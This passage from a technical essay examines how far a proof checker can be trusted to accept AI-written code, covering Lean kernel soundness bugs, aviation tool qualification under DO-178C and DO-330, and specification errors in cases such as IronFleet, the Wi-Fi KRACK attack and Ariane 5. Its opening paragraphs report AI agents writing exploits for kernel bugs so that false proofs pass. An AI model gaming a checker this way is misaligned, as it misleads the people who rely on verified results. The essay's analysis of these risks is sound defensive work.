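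De Moura defends the method in his postmortem on the grounds that the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs and that a current version of nanoda would have rejected it. That was a fair reading in early August, but the proposition bug fixed three weeks later weakens it, because current versions of both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. According to Lean's list of kernel soundness fixes, some of the bugs survive export and also affect Comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. Adding one is still good advice, although nanoda alone wouldn't have caught all of these bugs.

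Breitner calls the fear of cheating agents theoretical. Writing in December 2026, he hadn't seen any agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. His experience is better evidence of what models usually do than of what they can do, since OpenAI's agent wrote two exploits for one bug. He also wouldn't have seen a successful exploit that nobody noticed. Breitner regards verified checkers as the real fix.

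Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that a Lean check is useful despite soundness bugs and cheating models, but does not settle everything. For AI-generated code, it calls for further tests before anyone relies on the result.

If con-leche's theorem holds, a mistake in its checking algorithm can't lead it to accept a proof of `False`. To get one accepted, a generator would have to find a fault in the compiler, the runtime or the hardware, and if con-ron is also running, the fault would have to affect both programs. That is a much harder search than the one that succeeded in July. A recipient of a valuable proof from an untrusted model should therefore run both verified kernels and at least one kernel written by different people. The recipient should also keep the exported file to recheck it whenever somebody reports a new bug.

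## Qualifying the checker under safety standards

A soundness theorem like con-leche's may convince an engineer, but on an aircraft project the certification authority must accept the checker too. *Certification* is the authority's legal recognition that a product complies with the regulations. Cofer (2015) explains in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* that a project qualifies a tool to obtain *certification credit*, meaning that the tool's result counts towards something the rules require. Authorities grant this credit only within a particular project, so each project has to qualify the tool for its own use, even if a vendor sells it a package of evidence.

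### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. DO-178C sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, one of which is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements it implements.

A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires. The qualification evidence must give at least as much confidence as the activity would have.

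If an AI model writes the valve function and engineers review and test it exactly as they would a colleague's code, the model needs no qualification. A checker also needs none if the engineers run it only to catch mistakes early and still carry out every required review and test. It needs qualification once the project wants the checker's acceptance of the code to replace part of the review.

### Three criteria and five levels

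DO-178C classifies tools by the harm that an error in the tool could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the project also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. An example is a proof tool whose results replace certain tests.
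- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the project claims credit only for the verification that the tool itself performs. An example is a program that checks source code against a coding standard.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| The tool falls under | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
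|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same proof tool can fall under criterion 2 on one project and criterion 3 on another, depending on the credit the project claims. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that criterion 2 is stricter because the standard relies on several successive filters for errors. A project that drops an activity because of a tool's result removes one of those filters.

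### The level A case

If a project uses a code generator for level A software and doesn't verify the generated code, it must qualify the generator at TQL-1. If it verifies the code in full, the generator needs no qualification. When a checker does some of that verification, the checker needs qualification at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the project also uses its result to justify dropping other activities.

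The checker gets a lower qualification level because it can fail to notice an error but can't put one into the aircraft. DO-330 describes this arrangement in FAQ D.7, and *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) works out the levels for several versions of it. The analysis has no official standing. Pothon published it as his own view because the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a working group of aviation specialists, had discussed the subject but couldn't agree on a paper.

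Sources differ on which tool qualification level (TQL) a checker needs. In *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, Taft, Richa and Toom assign TQL-4 to a separate tool that compares generated code with its source model, but they don't say how much certification credit they assume for it. For level A software, TQL-4 is right if the comparison also replaces other activities, and TQL-5 is right if it doesn't. A project should therefore agree with the certification authority on exactly which objectives the checker will cover before anyone prepares the evidence.

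### The evidence at each level

**TQL-5** places requirements only on the tool's user and requires no information about how the developer built the tool. The user writes a document called the *Tool Operational Requirements*, describing what the tool must do for the project, then installs the tool in the environment where it will run and tests it against those requirements. A review must also establish that the requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed.

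TQL-4 also needs evidence from the developer. The developer's requirements must describe every function of the tool, including those this user doesn't need, and give some detail of its architecture. Somebody must verify that the tool meets these requirements. Vendors of commercial tools often can't or won't supply such data. The project can then qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit, or produce the missing data itself.

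TQL-1 requires essentially the same evidence as level A flight software: plans, requirements, design, code, tests, and analyses of how thoroughly the tests cover the requirements and the code. The tests must also exercise the outside components the tool relies on, such as routines for managing files or allocating memory.

Taft and colleagues say that estimates of the effort to qualify a tool at TQL-1 often run to hundreds of hours per thousand lines of the tool's code. They put the cost of qualifying a 100,000-line tool at about five million dollars. In 2016 they knew of one commercial code generator for graphical models that had reached TQL-1, the one in the SCADE tool suite.

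None of these levels requires a proof that the checker is sound. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, requires the underlying method to be sound, and Cofer says the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers. Tool qualification covers whether the program implements the method correctly, and at TQL-5 it consists mostly of tests. Ordinary tests rarely reveal soundness bugs, so a checker could qualify at TQL-5 with a bug like the one in Lean's kernel that let it accept the false Collatz proof.

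A soundness proof doesn't replace the tests. Taft and colleagues point out that DO-178C still relies heavily on testing and that each project has to qualify a tool in its own environment. Cofer sees a mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires and the right way to establish trust in formal tools. But he warns against demanding more at TQL-5, because that would discourage projects from using such tools. A project that depends on a checker should want both a soundness proof and tests, even though it gets qualification credit only for the tests.

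### What verified output doesn't earn

A project gets less credit for verifying the output of an unqualified generator than for qualifying the generator. Under FAQ D.8 of DO-330, a project with a qualified code generator may claim credit for some of the tests of the generated software, depending on how it qualified the generator. It can do so because engineers did equivalent work during qualification. They ran the generator on a representative set of input models, tested the results, and analysed how well the set covered the requirements.

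With an unqualified generator, nobody has done that work. Pothon concludes that the project gets credit for verifying the source code but no relief from testing. A proof tool qualified under criterion 2 might still justify omitting particular tests, but the project would have to base that argument on what the proof establishes, since the generator provides no evidence for it.

The checker may not cover all of the source-code objectives either. Pothon goes through them one by one:

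| Objective for the source code | What the checker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Complies with the detailed requirements | Detect incorrect code and any undocumented function |
| Complies with the software architecture | Detect every departure, including in the flow of data and control |
| Is verifiable | Check clearly defined rules about verifiability |
| Conforms to standards | Check the coding standard; it earns credit only for the rules it checks |
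| Is traceable to requirements | Detect every requirement that the code leaves out; a person still reviews the generator's log |
| Is accurate and consistent | Check what it can; worst-case running time, stack use and floating-point arithmetic need further work |

A check that only compares behaviour leaves much of this table uncovered. If the AI model implemented the valve function as a lookup table of 10,201 precomputed outputs, a translation validator would accept the code as long as every entry was right. But the lookup table might not fit into the controller's memory, it might violate the coding standard, and a reviewer would struggle to trace any entry to a requirement. Projects therefore usually combine several qualified tools with manual reviews and analyses.

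### Writing the checker's requirements

A checker can be a much smaller program than a generator and still be harder to specify. A typical requirement for a generator gives the code for one element of the input model. For a block that limits the valve's position, it might be:

> The generated code shall be `out = min(max(request, lo), hi)`.

Pothon obtains the checker's requirement by rewording this as error detection:

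> The checker shall report an error if the code is not exactly `out = min(max(request, lo), hi)`.

This is workable for a conventional generator, which writes the same code for the same block every time. An AI model might instead write `max(min(request, hi), lo)`, which gives the same result because `lo` never exceeds `hi`. To allow for that, the requirement has to be equal behaviour instead of identical text, and somebody has to define equal behaviour for every construct the model might use.

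The checker's requirements must also cover mistakes that are absent from a generator's requirements, such as functions that nobody asked for. Pothon finds such mistakes difficult to specify except in general terms. The tests must show that the checker detects errors in every permitted combination of model elements, and there can be a very large number of combinations.

He reports that projects have successfully applied the approach to generators of configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the full content of the output in advance. He expects little benefit for functional code, but he is judging qualification effort under DO-178C and assumes that the alternative is to qualify the generator. That is hardly an option for an AI model. Nobody derived the model's weights from written requirements through a design, so its developer has no documents tracing the weights back to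 requirements.

### Avoiding a common cause of error

If the checker contains the same mistake as the generator, it will accept the faulty output. FAQ D.7 therefore calls for *common-cause avoidance* and gives two ways to achieve it. One is to have separate people develop the two tools in separate projects, though not necessarily in separate organisations. The other is to use a different technical approach, as when a student checks an algebraic solution by a second method. The project must also show that neither tool can interfere with the other, for instance by changing its output files.

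Pothon adds that the tools can't share components such as libraries. Even writing both in the same programming language may be a problem, since one compiler bug could then affect both. In the valve example, a generator and a checker that shared a library with unbounded integers would both miss the 8-bit wraparound.

A proof doesn't automatically remove this concern. Taft and colleagues warn that when the same project develops a translator's formal specification, proofs and code together, the authority will worry about common errors. If the developers misunderstand the input language, they may write that misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that the code follows the flawed specification.

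One way to check a generator is to write a second one and compare the outputs. Pothon shows that the comparison alone meets no objective, because matching outputs can both be wrong. The project has to either qualify the second generator and the comparison program together, as one verification tool at TQL-5, or review the second generator's output by hand and qualify only the comparison program. Manual review makes sense only if the second generator's output is easier to review than the first's, but then the two outputs may be too different to compare easily.

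Running several checkers earns only limited credit. Pothon thinks unqualified tools earn none, however many there are, so the six Lean kernels that run under `lake check --paranoid` would not count unless the project had qualified at least one of them. He sees a modest benefit under criterion 2 for level A and B software, where two sufficiently different tools, each qualified at TQL-5, might be acceptable in place of one at TQL-4. This would help when a vendor won't release development data. Cofer asks whether either of two independent model checkers that check each other needs qualification, and answers "Probably".

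DO-178C and DO-330 don't provide rules for these reductions. Pothon advises applicants to set out the reasoning and the evidence of dissimilarity in their certification plan and to submit it to the authority as early as possible.

### Alt-Ergo and Kind 2

The most concrete figure for qualification effort comes from Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver that Airbus wanted to use in verifying C code for the A350. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how the French research institute Inria prepared its qualification package. Alt-Ergo is small for a solver, at about 10,000 lines. The package contained 65 pages describing the qualified parts and about 600 tests, and Inria turned off every unqualified feature. The work took two to three person-months and led to some improvements in the code, but it would have to be repeated for any later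 version.

Tinelli considers this approach infeasible for the major solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code. He proposes that they produce proofs, so that a project can qualify a proof checker instead. Xia and DiVito (2005) had already suggested simplifying the model checker on the client's side to make qualification cheaper.

NASA commissioned two studies of the problem between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the one led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins. The study simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker that tries to prove that a control program never violates a given property. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) report in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* that the study also investigated whether a project could qualify a small checker for Kind 2's proofs instead of Kind 2 itself.

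When Kind 2 reports that a property $P$ always holds, it can output a certificate $(k, \varphi)$. The formula $\varphi$ must imply $P$. It must also hold in the first $k$ states of every run, and whenever it holds in $k$ successive states, it must hold in the next one. For the property that the valve's position stays between 0 and 100, $k = 1$ is enough and $\varphi$ can be the property itself, because the position starts in that range and each cycle that begins in the range also ends in it.

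The check then proceeds in three steps:

1. Kind 2 writes these conditions as formulas for an SMT solver.
2. The solver CVC4 proves the formulas and writes out its proof in a format called LFSC.
3. The LFSC checker, which has about 3,500 lines of C++, confirms the proof.

The proof covers the formulas, but Kind 2 may have translated the original program into them incorrectly. The team therefore also translated the program with JKind, a comparable tool from Rockwell Collins, and had Kind 2 prove that the two translations behave alike, with a certificate for that proof too. This is an example of common-cause avoidance, because a translation error goes undetected only if both tools make it.

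In preliminary measurements, an SMT solver confirmed eight of ten smaller certificates in under a second. The three largest certificates took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as Kind 2 had needed to find them. The slowest took almost three hours, compared with 56 minutes for Kind 2's own run. These times measure a general solver working through the formulas again, before the small checker receives any proof, so they are weak evidence of the small checker's speed. They show that a certificate with few hints can leave most of the work to the recipient. *Proof Certificates*, part of Kind 2's documentation, describes a script that downloads and builds the LFSC checker, so users can set up the whole chain themselves.

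The qualification was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether an authority would accept this arrangement on a real aircraft. Qualifying the small checker may also save less work than the difference in code size suggests. At TQL-5, the user tests what the tool does and needs no evidence about its source code, so a large model checker can qualify without anybody reading its code. The small checker has a clearer advantage at TQL-4, where its developer must document every function. It also changes less often than the tools whose proofs it checks, so the project should have to requalify it less often.

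NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that in the other study, Kestrel Technology simulated the qualification of the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk. Kestrel also looked at chains of such tools, where an error in one can undermine the results of the next.

### Simulink Code Inspector

Simulink Code Inspector, a commercial product from MathWorks, compares C code with the graphical model it came from. According to MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* (2017), it checks that every element of the model that needs code has correct code, and that every line of code traces back to the model. The second check deals with the undocumented functions that Pothon found so difficult to specify. The tool supports only a subset of the modelling language. MathWorks sells a kit with the documents needed for qualification but gives no figures for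 effort or for errors found, so its account doesn't show how well the tool works.

### Cars, railways and nuclear plants

Cofer notes that the DO-178C criteria for choosing a tool qualification level are unique to aviation. Another industry can use DO-330 if it defines its own criteria, but most safety standards have their own rules for tools.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers assign each tool a *tool confidence level*. They first decide whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, they estimate how likely another measure is to prevent or detect the malfunction. If they have high confidence in detection, the tool gets the lowest level and needs no qualification. A reliable checker can therefore free the generator from qualification, as in aviation, but the engineers must then rate the checker in the same way.

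**IEC 61508**, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts development tools into three classes. A text editor is usually T1. A checker is T2, because it can miss an error but can't create one. A compiler or code generator is T3, because its output contributes to the program that runs. **EN 50716**, which replaced the railway software standard EN 50128 in 2023, uses the same classes. For a T3 tool, it accepts evidence that the project will detect failures in the tool's output, which allows a project to use an unqualified generator with a trusted checker.

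Railway suppliers already use checkers of proof logs to verify *interlockings*, the systems that prevent conflicting train movements. In Prover Technology's Prover Certifier, separately developed translators convert the design into the prover's language. The proof engine then writes a log of its proof, and a separate, simpler program checks the log. The supplier doesn't have to justify trusting the proof engine, which is the most complicated part.

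CompCert, the verified C compiler, is an example of qualifying the generator. Kästner and colleagues reported in 2018 that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen had used it for the control software of emergency power generators in nuclear plants, with certification under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. The correctness proof was part of the certification evidence, but it ended at assembly code, so the vendor supplied another tool to compare the linked executable with that code.

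CompCert's proof is less useful in aviation, because projects there already test the compiled program. This testing counts as verification of the compiler's output, so projects rarely have to qualify a compiler. Cofer says a qualified compiler or code generator "does not buy you much".

### AI-written code

There is no well-known case of a project that obtained certification credit for AI-written code because a qualified checker had accepted it. Certification files are mostly confidential, so an unpublicized one may exist. The cases above all involve conventional tools.

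DO-178C doesn't seem to rule out qualifying the checker instead of the generator, since no tool of any kind needs qualification if the project fully verifies its output. The applicant could qualify a checker at TQL-5 for a few well-defined objectives, such as compliance with the detailed requirements. The applicant would verify timing, stack use and compliance with the coding standard by other means, and test the software as thoroughly as if a person had written it. A new version of the AI model would then change nothing in the qualification evidence, because none of it is about the model.

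Common-cause avoidance may be harder to argue. FAQ D.7 dates from 2011, and its idea of separate development personnel has no obvious equivalent when the same AI model writes both the code and the checker. Even in separate sessions, the model could easily make the same error about C arithmetic in both. An applicant would have a stronger case with a checker that predates the model, or one that other people wrote and that works by a different method.

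## Turning the requirement into a specification

A qualified and provably sound checker can still accept code that does the wrong thing if the specification doesn't express the requirement. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the expected behaviour of 108 open-source libraries into Lean specifications. They concede that nobody can directly check whether such a specification matches the intended behaviour, so they rely on indirect checks. Formalising the requirement wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the result would be another specification that somebody has to compare with what people need.

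In the valve example, the requirement so far has been that the position may change by at most 5 points per cycle. Suppose this was a misreading, and the engineers who look after the pipe had asked for at most 5 points per second, because faster movement causes pressure surges. The controller runs every 20 milliseconds, or 50 times a second, so a limit of 5 points per cycle permits 250 points per second and lets the valve open fully in 0.4 seconds instead of 20.

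Every check described so far still passes. The reference code meets the specification on all 10,201 input pairs, a translation validator accepts any faithful rewrite of it, and Lean accepts a proof that the limit holds.

### Repairing the formula

Five points per second is a tenth of a point per cycle. The positions are whole numbers, so the specification has to cover several cycles at once. Write $out_t$ for the position after cycle $t$. An obvious attempt is

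$$\forall t:\quad |out_{t+50} - out_t| \le 5.$$

This formula is wrong too, because it compares positions one second apart and ignores everything in between. A valve could open fully over 20 cycles, close over the next 20, wait for 10 and start again. It would always be exactly where it was a second earlier, so it would satisfy the formula, and it would even respect the old limit of 5 per cycle. The specification has to add up the movements:

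$$\forall t:\quad \sum_{i=1}^{50} |out_{t+i} - out_{t+i-1}| \le 5.$$

This version still allows a jump of 5 in a single cycle if the valve then stays still for the other 49. Only someone who knows the pipe can decide whether that is acceptable. The repair also changes the program, since the function now has to store the valve's recent movements in addition to using `prev` and `request`.

### Four ways to lose the requirement

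The per-second limit can go missing at different points between the pipe and the formula:

- **Wrong requirement.** The engineers ask for 5 points per second, but the pipe already suffers surges at 3.
- **Mistranslation.** The requirement is right, but the formula limits the movement per cycle instead of per second.
- **Omission.** The formula limits the movement but contains no condition that the valve should approach the requested position. A function that always returns `prev` then passes.
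- **False assumption about the environment.** The formula takes for granted that 50 cycles last one second. If a new processor runs the controller every 10 milliseconds, they last half a second, and accepted code may move the valve by 10 points per second.

Different people can catch different errors. An engineer who knows the pipe may spot the wrong requirement without seeing the code, but only someone who reads both the sentence and the formula can find the mistranslation. Omissions are harder to see because every line of the specification is correct. A false assumption may do no harm for years, until somebody changes the hardware.

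### Validation and verification in avionics

*Verification* establishes whether a product meets its stated requirements, and *validation* establishes whether those are the right requirements. A formal checker does only verification, and software certification in aviation is mostly limited to it too. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, the earlier standard DO-178B "addresses verification, but not validation" and takes the system requirements, including those for safety, as input.

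Those requirements come from a separate process with its own standards. Cofer lists ARP 4754A for system development and ARP 4761 for safety assessment, and describes DO-178C as mainly a design-assurance document, not a safety document. So if the system engineers allow 5 points per second but the pipe tolerates only 3, the software team can meet every objective of DO-178C and still deliver a valve controller that damages the pipe.

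The conversion from seconds to cycles does fall within the software process. Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, those into low-level requirements and an architecture, and those into code. At each step somebody verifies the result against the input. A mistake in the first step needs to be found there, because the low-level requirements that a checker compares with the code will already contain it. Ordinary tests may not reveal it either, because tests under DO-178C are based on the software requirements. A tester who reads "5 per cycle" expects the valve to open in 0.4 seconds.

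### What DO-333 asks of a formal analysis

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, deals directly with the step from sentence to formula. Four members of the group that drafted it described the proposed guidance in 2010: Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. A project that uses a formal analysis as certification evidence has to establish several things:

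1. The notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
2. The method is sound.
3. The project has described and justified every assumption, for instance about the target computer or the range of the data.
4. Each formal statement is a *conservative* representation of the informal requirement.

A formula is conservative if everything that satisfies it also satisfies the requirement. A limit of 4 points per second would be a conservative version of the valve requirement, though it might reject useful code. A limit of 5 per cycle isn't conservative, and a reviewer checking for this property would have to ask how long a cycle lasts. Brown and colleagues warn that the property is hard to establish when the formula differs greatly from the sentence.

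A formal analysis covers all cases of a requirement, but it doesn't ensure that every necessary requirement has been included. Under the proposed guidance, a project that wants to replace tests of the executable code with formal analysis must therefore show that its set of requirements is complete. Each input condition must have a specified output, and each output must have specified input conditions. The project must also look for unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs. If it can't show completeness, it must use structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised.

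For the valve, the completeness check would expose the missing condition about the request. With the valve at 40 and a request for 90, the range and step limits permit every output from 35 to 45, so they don't determine which one the controller should produce. But the check wouldn't expose the timing fault, because a specification can give exactly one output for every input and still use the wrong unit of time.

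People have to do most of this work, although tools can help with parts of it:

| What the project has to establish | Who or what can decide it |
|---|---|
| The formal requirements don't contradict each other | A tool, within the limits of the logic |
| The code meets the formal requirements | The checker |
| Each input condition has a specified output | Partly a tool, if the requirements are formal |
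| The formula is at least as strict as the sentence | A reviewer |
| A requirement that the developers added is correct and necessary | A reviewer |
| The method is sound | Experts, usually through published proofs |
| The assumptions hold on the real system | Engineers, with measurements and tests |
| The system requirement is right | System engineers, outside the software process |

Brown and colleagues allow "review or analysis" for comparing the formula with the sentence. Because the sentence is in ordinary language, someone still has to judge what it means. They also expect testing to remain mandatory and the main way to verify the executable code.

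Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* gives examples of such evidence by applying theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. Cofer and Miller say the material doesn't represent a complete certification effort, so it illustrates the method but can't show how often reviewers miss a wrong formula.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

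The best evidence on where verified software fails comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and whose developers had proved important parts correct. By reading code and running tests, the team found 16 bugs:

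| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to execute a repeated request twice |

The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the implementation of the distributed protocols, the difficult part that the developers had verified. The 11 bugs in the connecting code all came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may lose packets or deliver them twice. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

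One of the two specification bugs was an omission. IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests and executed each only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't count this property as part of the guarantee they were proving, so they added a comment to the source. An application programmer who expected the property could still have deployed verified code and ended up with duplicate transactions. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, use this kind of case as an example of a specification that may guarantee too little or too much.

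The other specification bug was a mistranslation in a test program for Chapar's clients. The program was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever the post announcing it did, but it checked the post again instead, so the condition was always true.

The team also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the deployed systems are much larger and have many more users. In a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the relevant comparison is with other ways of verifying software on the same budget. The study doesn't make that comparison. Its results do suggest checking the interfaces first in accepted code, since those that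 contained the verified systems' bugs typically had only a few hundred lines. The known bugs in lean-zip, a more recent verified compression program, also lay outside the proved part.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh session key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a proof for the standard that defines this handshake. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack the handshake.

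The device installs the session key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth as confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. The attack exploits this:

1. The attacker blocks the confirmation.
2. The access point repeats the third message, and the attacker passes it on.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to the starting value.
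4. The device encrypts new packets with combinations of key and counter that it has already used.

In the most common Wi-Fi encryption, key and counter together produce a stream of bits $k$, which the device combines with each message by exclusive or, written $\oplus$. If two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ use the same stream, an eavesdropper who combines the encrypted versions gets

$$(m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

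The key has dropped out. Anyone who knows or can guess one of the messages can now read the other.

The attack doesn't contradict the proof. Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the proof established that the session key stays secret and that the device and the access point confirm each other's identity. Both are still true during the attack. The proof didn't model when a device should install the key, so it couldn't rule out installing it twice. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, assuming that no counter value repeats under one key. Slides by Vanhoef (2017) add that nobody had proved the combination secure. An omission in the handshake's specification made the encryption proof's assumption false.

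Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by refusing a repeated third message of the handshake. This protected them from the main attack, though a related attack on another handshake still worked against both. A checker that enforced the standard exactly would have rejected this safer behaviour. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's blog post on the attack, says that "definitions really, really matter" in formal analysis.

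Repairing the standard took several attempts. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found attack variants that got around both their own first countermeasures and the one in the revised standard. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. The model included the counters, the repeated messages and a sleep mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. The paper used it to prove that certain countermeasures are sufficient. It describes the 2005 work as proof sketches, but a machine-checked version of the same theorem would have left the same gap.

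### A false assumption in Ariane 5

A software failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance units ran software written for Ariane 4, which converted a measurement related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, with a maximum of 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the value couldn't get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the conversion failed. Both guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

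The official inquiry board found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the requirements for the unit, and that the supplier had followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after such an error. Nobody had formally verified this software, but a proof that relied on Ariane 4's range of values would have been correct and still offered no protection on the new rocket.

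### Has the problem only moved?

One could object from these cases that the strategy only moves the problem, because people must now get a formula right instead of the code, and fewer of them can read the formula. Brown and colleagues give this objection some support, reporting general agreement that most errors in software development now come from the requirements rather than the source code. If so, even a perfect check of the code removes only the smaller part of the risk. However, they were describing conventional development in 2010, and AI-written code may contain a larger share of coding errors.

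One reply is that specifications are shorter than programs, so people can review them more thoroughly, but short specifications tend to be weak. Cofer's slides include a requirement that exactly one mode of a flight guidance system is active. That takes a single line, however complicated the mode logic is, but a system that never left its first mode would satisfy it. The slides also include a requirement for correct transitions between modes, and a formal version of that would probably have to repeat much of the logic.

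A specification can also be reused. An AI model may rewrite the valve function every month while the limit on the valve's speed stays the same, so one careful review of the specification can serve many versions of the code. This works only while the specification's assumptions hold. Ariane 5 reused a component that had worked on Ariane 4, and the reuse made an old assumption dangerous.

Specifications are also easier to challenge, because people can derive consequences from them before any code exists. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value. This behavior is clearly unacceptable, so the proof made the omission obvious. But someone has to think of the challenge. The Wi-Fi standard and the 2005 proof were public for 12 years before anyone published the attack, and a company's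 private specification will have far fewer readers.

Fonseca and colleagues give another argument that doesn't depend on length. In ordinary software, one mistake in the code is enough to cause a failure. In a verified component, a mistake that violates the intended property goes undetected only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake. They think this redundancy helps explain why they found no protocol bugs.

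### When the specification is as long as the code

The valve function is a good test of these replies, because a full specification of it is about as long as the code. Leave the per-second limit aside and keep the original 5 per cycle. The output should then be the permitted position closest to the request:

$$out = \underset{v \,\in\, \{lo,\dots,hi\}}{\arg\min}\; |v - request|, \qquad lo = \max(0,\, prev-5), \quad hi = \min(100,\, prev+5).$$

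Reviewing this formula takes as much effort as reviewing the three lines of reference code, so the argument from length fails here. Checking the code against the formula can still catch some errors, such as the 8-bit wraparound in the AI-written variant, which the formula doesn't share. It can't catch the confusion of seconds and cycles, because the formula and the code both came from the same misread sentence and therefore agree.

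The benefit therefore depends on who wrote the code and the specification, and what they worked from. If one AI model writes both from the same prompt, they can share a mistake, just as a generator and its checker can. If the model writes the specification from the finished code, it may copy even a plain coding error into the specification. A team gets more from the check if someone who hasn't seen the code writes the specification from the original requirement and a person who knows the valve then reviews it.

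For large systems, the choice is usually between a long specification and an incomplete one. The Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, says formal specifications are rarely complete and gives the protocol that Verdi implements as an example. Even the Lean specifications by Li and colleagues cover only several core functions from each library. When the full specification would be as long as the program, a team can specify a few short properties whose violation would be serious, such as the limit on the valve's speed, and use tests and reviews for the rest. The sceptic is then right about everything outside those properties, but for each property people have to get only one line right instead of the whole program.

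### World models as part of the specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending the method from code to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their scheme combines a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier must show that the AI's actions satisfy the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated bound on the probability of failure.

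For the valve, the world model would describe the pipe, the fluid and the pump. The safety specification could then limit the pressure directly instead of using 5 points per second as a substitute, which would remove the risk of choosing the wrong speed limit. But the trusted base would then include the physics of the pipe, and a worn seal or an air bubble could make the model false while the proof remained valid.

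Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, doubt that anyone can model biology or human society accurately enough for strong guarantees, or obtain the data on the current state of the world that such a model would need. A more detailed model also gives people more to review, which makes the problem of long specifications harder. Britain's research agency ARIA is pursuing the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. There is no well-known case of an AI system operating in an open environment on the basis of such a proof. The proposal looks more practical for engineered systems like the valve, where the physics is well understood and engineers can measure whether the model still fits.

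## Testing whether the specification says enough

The first specification of the valve function limits only the range and the step size. It therefore accepts both the faulty 8-bit variant, which can't keep the valve shut, and a function that never moves the valve.

The stronger specification, which requires the allowed position nearest the request, rejects both functions. The faulty variant fails on 35 pairs, the same ones where it differs from the reference code. The function that never moves the valve fails on 10,100 pairs and passes only on the 101 where the request equals the current position.

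Somebody had to think of a valve that never moves to see the gap. Several techniques make the search less dependent on such ideas.

### Preconditions that exclude too much

Most specifications consist of a precondition $Pre(x)$ on the input and a postcondition $Post(x,y)$ that relates input and output. Before using one, a team can check two formulas:

$$\exists x:\; Pre(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x:\; Pre(x) \Rightarrow \exists y:\; Post(x,y).$$

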